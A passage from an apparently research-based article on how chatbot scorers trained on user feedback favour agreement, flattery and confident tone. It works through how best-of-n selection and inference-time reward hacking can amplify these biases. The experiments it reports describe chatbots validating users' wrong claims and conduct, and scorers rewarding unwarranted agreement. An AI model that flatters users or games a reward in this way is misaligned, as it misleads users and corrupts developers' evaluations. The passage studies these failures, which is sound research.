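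Averaging is the main reason, as it was with the Alexa Prize ratings. Suppose one version's responses should score 0.05 higher than another's, and the scorer makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1 on each response. Over 10,000 prompts the errors largely cancel, and the better version gets the higher average score almost every time. The scorer would pick the better version only about 51 per cent of the time if it compared just one response from each.

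The scorer was much more accurate than that on single messages, but the test was a different one. Given one message with a heart and one without, it gave the first a higher score 85 per cent of the time. Those messages came from different conversations, and much of what predicts a heart is the conversation. It helps to split the score into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + d(x,y)$$

Here c(x) is what the conversation so far contributes to the score, and d(x,y) is what the response adds. A scorer can distinguish a companionship chat from a request for a spreadsheet formula through c(x) alone. Every response in a candidate pool has the same c(x), so only d(x,y) affects the choice. In the comparison of versions, c(x) also cancels because the prompts were fixed, but the comparison uses the average of d(x,y) over thousands of prompts. If the ten versions differed mainly in cheerfulness, a scorer that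 measured only cheerfulness could have reached a high correlation.

Han and colleagues recognised the problem and tested it on a public dataset in which raters had chosen between two responses. They kept one response at random from each pair and labelled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A scorer trained on these separate responses was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full pairs, so single labels can teach a scorer to rank. But the random choice gave every prompt an equal chance of a 1 or a 0, so the scorer could not predict the label from the conversation and had to learn from the response. A scorer trained on real hearts can use the conversation to predict the label, which is easier than learning from the response.

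A second team at Meta found several such shortcuts in practice. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, built chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and trained models to predict thumbs-up, hearts, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictors of thumbs-up and continuation agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' choices about which chatbot versions were better. They still had biases that made them unsuitable as direct training rewards:

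- **Delay:** users skipped the thumb on a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the scorer favoured long answers over questions.
- **Endings:** users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common.
- **Conversation type:** the ratio of positive to negative labels differed between, say, romantic role-play and image requests, so the scorer could identify the type instead of judging the response.
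- **Earlier mood:** the scorer relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the response.

Conversation type and earlier mood mostly affect c(x). In a reranker, they add about the same amount to every candidate's score, so the main harm is that the scorer looks more accurate than it is. Delay and endings affect d(x,y), so they can change which response the user sees. If one candidate asks which magazine the poet has in mind and another gives a long verdict, a thumbs scorer with the delay bias will tend to choose the verdict. Nie and colleagues do not report the size of each bias. They kept the predictors of continuation and thumbs-up only as extra scores for choosing which candidate responses to train on, which is a form of best-of-n selection.

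### Why return visits are the hardest signal to attribute

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response, while a return visit follows a whole conversation. If a user gets thirty responses from a chatbot on Monday and comes back on Tuesday, a developer who trains on return visits must either give all thirty the same label or guess which ones mattered. Alana's developers faced the same problem when they applied one rating to every reply in a conversation, but their users were at least rating the conversation, whereas people also return to a chatbot because of a deadline, a notification or habit.

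Any single response has a tiny effect compared with this variation. Suppose 20 per cent of users return, and one better response would raise that to 20.1 per cent. A randomised experiment would need about 2.5 million users in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. Ordinary logs don't contain that comparison, since each user saw only one response at each point and the logs don't show what they would have done after another. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.

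Return visits work better for comparing whole systems, as Chai did with its rerankers, because the comparison does not require attributing a visit to any one response.

### Ratings and follow-up messages

Ratings are judgements that users are asked to give, rather than spontaneous reactions, but they are rough. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the ratings people gave chatbots with what the same people said in a short interview straight after the conversation. The ratings were much more lenient than the opinions in the interviews and only weakly correlated with them.

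People are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices between pairs of responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and chose the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If each person has a settled preference and expresses it with the same reliability each time, a single choice matches that preference about 80 per cent of the time. Even a scorer that predicted these preferences perfectly would then appear to be wrong on about one choice in five. The sample is small, but it suggests that noise in the labels accounts for some of the gap between a scorer's accuracy and 100 per cent.

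Follow-up messages carry more information than a thumb, since the user may explain what went wrong. Reducing them to good or bad loses most of that information. Liu and colleagues trained two models towards praised responses and away from criticised ones. One model improved on both of their benchmarks with WildChat data, while the second hardly changed on one benchmark and got slightly worse on the other.

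In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise responses that users had criticised, with and without the text of the criticism. Seeing the criticism raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for a large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for a small one. These figures are approximate, because a language model judged what counted as fixed and its judgements on the real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. Only 47.9 per cent of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question, which limits what a general scorer can learn from them. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the recipe was bad.

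A scorer can nevertheless learn something about accuracy from complaints, which did not happen with hearts at Meta. Peng and colleagues sorted users' follow-ups into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks, and trained scorers to predict the level. On a benchmark designed to separate factual accuracy from attractive style, their larger scorer chose correctly 69.7 per cent of the time, against 62.8 per cent for the best of eight conventional reward models. They suggest this is because users object to answers that are long and wrong. An approval scorer's biases therefore depend heavily on the kind of feedback used to train it.

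This only works when the user is right. If the poet replies, "No, it is a sonnet", the message looks like a correction, and the honest response gets a low label. The check that Peng and colleagues applied to complaints about refusals would not catch this mislabeling.

### Do people who label their own prompts prefer agreement more?

The poet's complaint is an example of what Shapira and colleagues call author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. They conjecture that it produces more sycophantic scorers than labelling by independent raters does. Any rater may prefer a response because it sounds supportive or matches their own beliefs, but someone who has just stated a false belief is much more likely to hold it than an independent rater is.

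A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of raters could matter. Suppose that people who hold a misconception prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it 70 per cent of the time, and that other people do so 30 per cent of the time. If one in ten independent raters shares the misconception, the raters will choose agreement 34 per cent of the time, and a scorer fitted to their choices will rank the correction first. If the raters are instead the people who wrote the prompts, and they all hold the misconception, they will choose agreement 70 per cent of the time and the scorer will rank agreement first.

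Thumbs, hearts, follow-up messages and return visits all come from the person who wrote the prompt. Paid labels sometimes do too. Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reports that annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses to it. But someone paid to invent a prompt may not believe what it says, so these labels are probably more independent than a user's thumbs.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture, and no direct test appears to have been published. A 2022 study, *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found that users' own satisfaction matched the minority view among outside annotators in about a third of the cases it examined. It did not examine whether users preferred agreement more than the annotators did.

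The closest evidence on agreement comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points in a dataset whose paid workers judged responses as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The conjecture predicts this order. Across all claims, though, the difference was slightly larger among the paid workers (10.6 points) than among Arena voters (8.6 points). The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so none of these gaps isolates the effect of writing the prompt oneself.

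A direct test would take prompts that contain a false belief and have both the users who wrote them and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses. Adding raters who share the belief but did not write the prompt would separate a preference for agreement with one's own beliefs from other effects of having written the prompt, such as wanting support. A company that shows users two responses and asks which they prefer already has the users' judgments.

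## Do the scorers prefer agreement, flattery and a confident tone?

In recorded choices, people slightly prefer responses that agree with them, more clearly prefer responses that validate their conduct, and slightly disfavor hedged wording. Scorers show all three biases, but in different proportions. Many give a higher score to a response that agrees with a user's wrong answer, even on questions that they otherwise score correctly, and most penalize expressions of doubt far more than people do.

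### Agreement in people's choices

The idea that human feedback rewards sycophancy owes much to Sharma and colleagues, who tested it in 2023 on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a regression that predicts the workers' choices from those labels:

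$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A shows more of feature i, −1 if response B does and 0 if they show it equally, and the weight αᵢ measures how much the feature counts. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a weighted sum of visible differences replacing the difference between two scores. It predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

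With everything else equal, even the most influential features raised a response's chance of winning only from 50 to about 56 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The workers also favoured truthful responses.

The label for matching the user's beliefs applies whether or not those beliefs were true. When a user is right, one of two equally truthful responses may agree more openly, and a worker may reasonably choose it. The positive weight on this label could therefore come mostly from agreement with users who were right.

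Bhattacharjee and colleagues dealt with this by grading each claim as well as each response. Their 41,783 examples come from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and each contains at least one claim by the user. The table breaks down the preference gap from the previous section, in percentage points. A positive figure means people chose the more agreeable response more often.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
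|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or personal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or personal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the 2023 regression, the gap is about four times as large for valid factual claims as for invalid moral ones, which suggests that the workers mostly rewarded agreement with users who were right. Contested moral claims fit that explanation less well. In HH-RLHF, the gap for these claims is as large as for valid claims, and in Chatbot Arena it is larger. A response that simply takes the user's side in a real dispute can also be sycophantic.

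A stricter measure counts only responses that agreed when they should have corrected or qualified something. In most pairs, both responses passed this test or both failed it. When only one failed, people chose it about 58 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 per cent in Chatbot Arena and 50 per cent in Community Alignment. (These percentages are calculated from the shares in the paper, which reports the differences as 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points of all pairs.)

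Chatbot Arena voters penalized responses more for wrongly challenging the user than for wrongly agreeing. When only one of the two responses wrongly challenged the user, voters rejected it about three times out of four. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a dislike of unjustified correction. A scorer trained on such votes could learn to give lower scores to all corrections, including justified ones.

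The gap also varied with the user's openness to disagreement. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 points when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 when the user invited it. For invalid claims from users who invited disagreement, the gap was −3.5 points, so these users slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. The gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

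Neither study settles how much people value unwarranted agreement for its own sake. The regression controlled for other qualities of a response but did not account for whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues considered whether the user was right but did not control for those other qualities. The two responses in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and if the better model also corrects users more often, its other strengths will hide some of the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also relied on a language model as the grader. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 test items, and in all 24 errors it flagged agreement that the humans found acceptable.

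The older claim holds in a narrower form. Human raters do favor agreement, but unwarranted agreement helps a response only a little on average, and almost not at all in Community Alignment. The large exception is in Chatbot Arena, where agreeing with false moral and personal claims helps much more. If those votes reflect what users like, a scorer that accurately predicts approval would share that bias.

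### Agreement in scorers

A scorer can favour unwarranted agreement more than the people whose choices trained it did. Suppose four in five users are right, and raters choose the agreeing response 65 per cent of the time when the user is right and 45 per cent when the user is wrong. Raters then choose agreement in 61 per cent of all pairs. A scorer that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn that overall rate, so it will rank agreement first even when the user is wrong, although most raters chose the correction in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a scorer may learn such a broad link between agreement and reward from preference data, but they did not train one to test this.

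In their second test, Sharma and colleagues directly examined a scorer, the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The preference model had been trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a benchmark of common false beliefs and a podcast that debunks health claims, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

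This model scored a sycophantic response above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher. But on the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the model still scored the sycophantic response higher 45 per cent of the time.

The 95 per cent figure overstates the preference for agreement. The bare corrections told users they were wrong without giving details, while each sycophantic response was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another preference model. A scorer that favoured only fuller answers, not agreement, would have produced much the same result. The 45 per cent figure comes from a fairer comparison, though it covers only the hardest items. Unusually persuasive sycophantic responses can also realistically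 arise in best-of-n selection, since a large candidate pool is more likely to contain them.

Crowd workers also compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic responses, with five workers judging each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because these workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, their mistakes mainly show how hard it is to judge a persuasive falsehood without checking it, and are weak evidence of how much people enjoy agreement with their own views.

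More recent scorers have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. They kept only questions where the model scored the right answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the model favored it. An ideal model would favor every right suggestion and no wrong ones.

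| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model is the clearest case of sycophancy, since it followed the user's suggestion whether it was right or wrong. The DeBERTa model is harder to interpret. It abandoned the right answer 40 per cent of the time even when the user had suggested it, which looks more like instability than sycophancy. The two Skywork-Qwen models share a training method, and the larger one favoured wrong suggestions much less often. This fits the idea that a scorer needs knowledge to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, although each model could pick the right answer when no suggestion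 was present.

Some of these choices may be scorer errors, and others may accurately predict user approval. A user who wants the right answer would be badly served by a scorer that prefers the wrong one, but might still give a thumbs-up at the time to a response that agrees with them. Fein and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same responses, so their test can't distinguish errors from accurate predictions.

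An LLM judge can get this bias from its rubric, as in the earlier supportiveness example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values and chose 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasised it and one that emphasised its opposite. The rubric emphasising social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

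The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the scores from each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately on 39.88 per cent of test prompts, compared with 36.93 per cent for those trained with the opposites and 37.89 per cent for a neutral rubric. The difference of 2.95 points between the emphasised values and their opposites is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values and reached 5.98 points for supportiveness.

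These 20 values are a worst case, because the researchers picked them to find the effect. Among another 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment also measured a model after training. A reranker that used the same judges to choose among finished responses might show a larger or smaller difference.

### Flattery and validation

Most experiments on what people like study validation, in which a chatbot tells users they acted well, rather than praise for a poem or an essay. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants in total.

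In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which the Reddit community r/AmITheAsshole had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant then read one AI response, which either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the community, and answered questions from the poster's point of view. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In half of the conditions, the chatbot was set up to affirm their actions at a rate similar to that of commercial models, and in the other half it was set up not to.

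In both experiments, participants rated the validating responses about 9 per cent higher in quality, a difference of about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale for the written conflicts and 0.5 for the live conversations. They also trusted the validating chatbot more and were more willing to use it again for similar questions. Because the researchers assigned the responses at random, this is stronger evidence than a correlation in preference data that validation itself raises approval.

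After the live conversation, the participants who had talked to the validating chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and they were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The advice that received high approval therefore probably served them and the other person less well.

These results describe a shared bias, since a scorer that ranked the validating response first would be predicting these participants correctly. The size of the effect in a reranker is less certain because each participant saw only one kind of response, and someone who read both side by side might notice the flattery. Participants also only said they intended to return, which is weaker evidence than a return visit.

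The experiments give indirect evidence on whether people prefer agreement more when the prompt is their own. The live participants had a personal stake in the conflict and the readers did not, yet the advantage in quality was no larger in the live conversations. This is not a proper test, because the written conflicts involved clear wrongdoing and the real ones were deliberately ambiguous.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again found that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility. They also found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. In the earlier version, the models cleared the user of fault in 51 per cent of the Reddit conflicts where the community had blamed the user. The candidate responses to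 this kind of question are therefore likely to include validating ones before any scorer is involved.

Preference votes provide more mixed evidence on validation than these experiments do. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, the annotators in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable response by 7.7 points. The other two datasets contained too few such claims to measure this preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Cheng's group, which found slightly more validation in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets.

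On the scorers' side, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, built a test called JudgeBiasBench from pairs of responses that people had already ranked. To test for sycophancy, a language model rewrote both responses. It removed agreement and flattery from the better response and added them to the worse one, with as few other changes as possible. A second model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which response was better. The researchers then measured how many of a scorer's correct choices became wrong:

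$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{\text{choices that were correct before rewriting and wrong after it}}{\text{choices that were correct before rewriting}}$$

They ran the same test for assertive wording. The table gives seven of their eighteen scorers.

| Scorer | Kind | Reversed by agreement or flattery | Reversed by assertive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 8.1% | 5.9% |
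| o4-mini | LLM judge | 14.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | LLM judge | 39.7% | 35.3% |
| Prometheus 7B | LLM judge with special training | 45.4% | 68.4% |
| Skywork-Llama, second version | Reward model | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama | Reward model | 19.8% | 20.7% |
| GRM-Llama3 | Reward model | 16.6% | 28.1% |

The stronger general-purpose judges and the reward models trained on larger, cleaner datasets did best. AllenAI-Llama did worse than Skywork-Llama, as in the test by Fein and colleagues. These two models scored almost the same on the original responses, so accuracy on ordinary pairs was a poor predictor of bias.

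For the best scorers, the reversal rate overstates the bias, because some close decisions change whenever the wording does. Across the nine kinds of change tested on Skywork-Llama, 288 correct choices became wrong and 243 wrong choices became correct, so accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Across twelve kinds of change tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 correct choices became wrong and 118 wrong choices became correct, and accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

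The test also mixes agreement with flattery. It can't show whether a scorer would reward praise in a response that also corrects the user.

### Confident tone

People seem to dislike hedging slightly, but there is little sign that they like emphasis. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected responses and 4.47 per cent of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95 per cent compared with 2.72 per cent. In direct comparisons, hedged text won 9 per cent less often than plain text and 8 per cent less often than emphatic text.

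Plain text may do well because readers take an answer without hedges as confident, even if it has no emphatic words. In a trivia game about obscure capital cities, the researchers showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answer and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time.

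Hedging hardly affects people's judgements when they can check the answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), which introduced the EMBER benchmark, nine people marked answers as right or wrong with the correct answer in front of them. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for plain answers, 87.3 for emphatic ones and 87.0 for hedged ones. Chatbot users rarely have the correct answer beside them, so their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may depend more on tone.

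LLM judges with the same advantage were much less consistent. When GPT-4o assessed correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7 per cent of the plain versions, 91.2 per cent of the emphatic versions and 73.7 per cent of the hedged ones. A small Llama 3 model's acceptance rate fell from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent when the answers were hedged. GPT-4 Turbo, however, accepted slightly more of the hedged answers than of the plain ones.

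The bias was weaker for GPT-4o when it compared two responses, which is closer to what a reranker does. It picked the correct response 93.3 per cent of the time when both were plain, and 88.3 per cent when the correct one was hedged and the wrong one was not. The small Llama model's accuracy dropped from 77.0 to 46.8 per cent, which is worse than chance.

Hedges could reverse a comparison between two language models. With a larger Llama 3 model as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, its win rate fell to 22.8 per cent. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) describes a similar effect in simulated job interviews, where the answers had the same technical content and differed only in tone. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters praised five confident answers for exceptional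 competence or deep understanding, and rated none of the hedged answers as showing clear understanding.

Reward models can also exaggerate the human bias. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested the OpenAssistant DeBERTa model, trained on the four datasets they had searched. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings in different tones. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that more than 99 per cent of raters preferred the plain one, but the raters in the datasets had only a mild preference.

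The two results are not strictly comparable, because the openings contained only tone and a hedge may seem odder in reply to a simple question about a capital city than in a long response. Still, the difference is so large that much of the penalty is probably scorer error.

A scorer isn't wrong every time it prefers a direct answer. For a scorer with enough knowledge, Fein and colleagues set out an order much like OpenAI's ranking of confident and hedged answers, where r is the score, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an expression of uncertainty:

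$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

All five reward models broke this order by significantly preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in ranking it above an incorrect one also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Both the recent models and the old DeBERTa model had this fault. However, JudgeBiasBench, which compares assertive with less assertive wording in longer responses, found only a small effect on the latest Skywork models.

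Stated confidence can raise a score even if the rest of the response stays the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Leng and colleagues in which reward models gave identical responses higher scores when a higher confidence number followed them. Fein and colleagues used the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead, and checked whether each reward model favored high confidence mainly on questions it could answer correctly. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, was 0.35 for the best model, Skywork-Llama, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama and 0.00 for the DeBERTa model. The better models' preference for confidence therefore partly matches their ability to answer, but too weakly for a high score to show that a confident answer is right.

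## Why does choosing from more candidates amplify a bias?

Best-of-n selection makes a trait more common when it is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses. A slight preference in the scorer can then become a large change in what users see. However, average scores don't determine whether the trait becomes more or less common. A scorer that favours agreement on average can select against it when n is large.

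### How selection reweights responses

A response's score quantile, U, is the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. The median response has U = 0.5, and a response that scores higher than 99 per cent of the others has U = 0.99.

For a response to win, each of the other n − 1 candidates must score no higher than it does. The candidates are independent, so the probability of this is U multiplied by itself n − 1 times. The response could also be the first candidate, the second or any other, which multiplies its chance by n. Selection therefore multiplies the probability that the user sees a given response by

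$$w = n\,U^{\,n-1}$$

| Score quantile of the response | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.5 | 0.0005 | almost 0 |
| 90th percentile | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 3.9 | 13.8 | 34 |
| Highest possible | 4 | 16 | 64 |

With four candidates, every response above about the 63rd percentile becomes more likely to reach the user than it would be without selection. With 64, only those above about the 94th do. A response at the 90th percentile then becomes less likely to reach the user, because a pool of 64 almost always contains something that scores higher.

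Shapira and colleagues turn this weight into a formula for the change in any trait. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects it. After selection, the probability of agreement is the average of A × nUⁿ⁻¹ over the base model's responses. The average of Uⁿ⁻¹ alone is 1/n, so subtracting the original probability of agreement leaves a covariance:

$$P_n(\text{agree}) - P_1(\text{agree}) = n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\;U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

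The covariance is positive if agreeing responses have a higher average Uⁿ⁻¹ than the rest, negative if they have a lower one, and zero if the averages are equal. The result is exact for every n and assumes only that two candidates never tie for the top score. It also holds for traits other than agreement, such as length, praise or hedging.

For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the covariance splits into two parts. If p is the share of the base model's responses that have the trait, the change equals

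$$n\,p(1-p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[U^{\,n-1}\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[U^{\,n-1}\mid A=0]\Big)$$

The difference in brackets measures how much higher one group reaches in the ranking than the other. If the base model never produces the trait, p(1 − p) is zero, so no scorer can amplify the trait, however biased it is.

Selection can amplify a trait even when it is rare. If only 1 per cent of responses agree with the user but they all score above the rest, a pool of 64 contains at least one of them 47 per cent of the time, and the system will then pick one. Selection cannot make a trait more than n times as common, however, because the weight on any response never exceeds n.

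### Two scorers with the same reward gap

Suppose that 30 per cent of the base model's responses agree with a false claim and 70 per cent correct it. Correcting responses score anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Consider two hypothetical scorers that treat agreeing responses differently:

- **Shifted scores:** agreeing responses score evenly between 0.2 and 1.2, so agreement adds 0.2 to every score.
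- **Clustered scores:** agreeing responses score evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, so they are never terrible and never outstanding.

Under both scorers, agreeing responses average 0.7 and correcting ones 0.5. The reward gap, the average score of agreeing candidates minus that of correcting ones, is 0.2 in each case. The outcomes are nevertheless opposite:

| Chance that the selected response agrees | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
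|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scores | 30% | 45% | 74% | 99% |
| Clustered scores | 30% | 38% | 16% | 0.5% |
| No difference in scores | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With shifted scores, only agreeing responses can score above 1. They make up a fifth of the agreeing responses, or 6 per cent of everything the base model writes. The chance that a pool contains none of them is 0.94ⁿ, which falls from 78 per cent at n = 4 to 2 per cent at n = 64. If the top score lies between 0.2 and 1, the winner agrees 30 per cent of the time, because the two groups appear there in their original proportions. If every candidate scores below 0.2, which happens with probability 0.14ⁿ, the winner corrects the user. Together these give

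$$P_n(\text{agree}) = 1 - 0.7\,(0.94^n) - 0.3\,(0.14^n)$$

With clustered scores, the top of the range belongs to corrections. A tenth of them score above 0.9, which is 7 per cent of all responses, and no agreeing response can beat them. Agreement can only win when the top score falls between 0.5 and 0.9. In that range agreeing responses are packed closely together and make up 51.7 per cent of the total, so

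$$P_n(\text{agree}) = 0.517\,(0.93^n - 0.35^n)$$

The chance that the selected response agrees with the user rises to 39 per cent at n = 3, then falls below its starting value by n = 8. A small pool often lacks an excellent correction, so a safe, pleasant response that agrees is selected. The chance falls as the pool grows because a large pool nearly always contains an excellent correction.

Something like the clustered pattern could well occur in practice. An acceptable agreeing response is easy to write, while corrections range from a bare "you're wrong" to a kind and useful explanation. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested ranked bare corrections below sycophantic responses but usually ranked explained corrections above them. Whether a larger pool helps would then depend on how often the base model writes an explained correction. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar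 case for models trained on a reward, in which every agreeing response scores 1, most corrections score 0, and a few score very highly. In that case, weak training pressure increases agreement, but strong pressure reduces it.

The reward gap can mislead even when the pool is small, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. With two candidates, the formula reduces to

$$P_2(\text{agree}) - P_1(\text{agree}) = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

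where q is the probability that a random agreeing response outscores a random correcting one. Suppose corrections score about 0, nine agreeing responses in ten score about 1, and the tenth is so grovelling that it scores −20. The average for agreement is −1.1, which looks like a scorer that punishes it. Yet agreement wins nine comparisons out of ten, and if 30 per cent of candidates agree, best-of-four returns an agreeing response about 72 per cent of the time.

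To estimate how much choosing among sixteen candidates will amplify a scorer's bias, a developer should therefore look at the top few per cent of scores on each prompt and count how many of those responses agree with the user. A benchmark that reports only average scores or accuracy on pairs omits the information that matters most at large n.

### How far selection moves from the base model

Researchers often measure selection strength by how far the selected responses are from the base model's ordinary ones, rather than by n. They usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average of the natural logarithm of the weight w over the selected responses. A value of 0 means that selection has changed nothing. The divergence is measured in nats, and 1 nat corresponds to responses becoming about 2.7 times as likely.

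The average of log(nUⁿ⁻¹) is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log U. For the winner of n draws, log U averages −1/n, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The distance from the base model is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64. Each doubling of the pool adds slightly less than 0.7 nats, so even very large pools stay fairly close by this measure.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. It is exact in the ideal case where the same response never comes up twice, and close to exact when every response is very improbable. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is at most 0.008 nats. Replies of a paragraph or more usually meet this condition.

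The formula may overstate the distance for short answers. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, the model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. A chatbot that answers "yes" or "no" is a similar case.

The distance also does not show which traits changed. In both examples above it is 3.17 nats at n = 64, although one scorer selects agreement 99 per cent of the time and the other 0.5 per cent. A limit on the distance restricts how much selection can change the responses, but the scorer still determines which traits become more common.

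### Overoptimisation as a winner's curse

A score is an estimate, and selection favours estimates that are too high. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value and so pays too much. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this winner's curse to best-of-n selection. As the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that the selected response won because its score was too high.

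An inflated score does not by itself make the selected response worse. Suppose a score is the true quality plus random noise, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of sixteen candidates will score about 2.5 above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 above average. In this example, larger pools still produce better responses, but quality rises half as fast as the score because the rest of the gain is noise.

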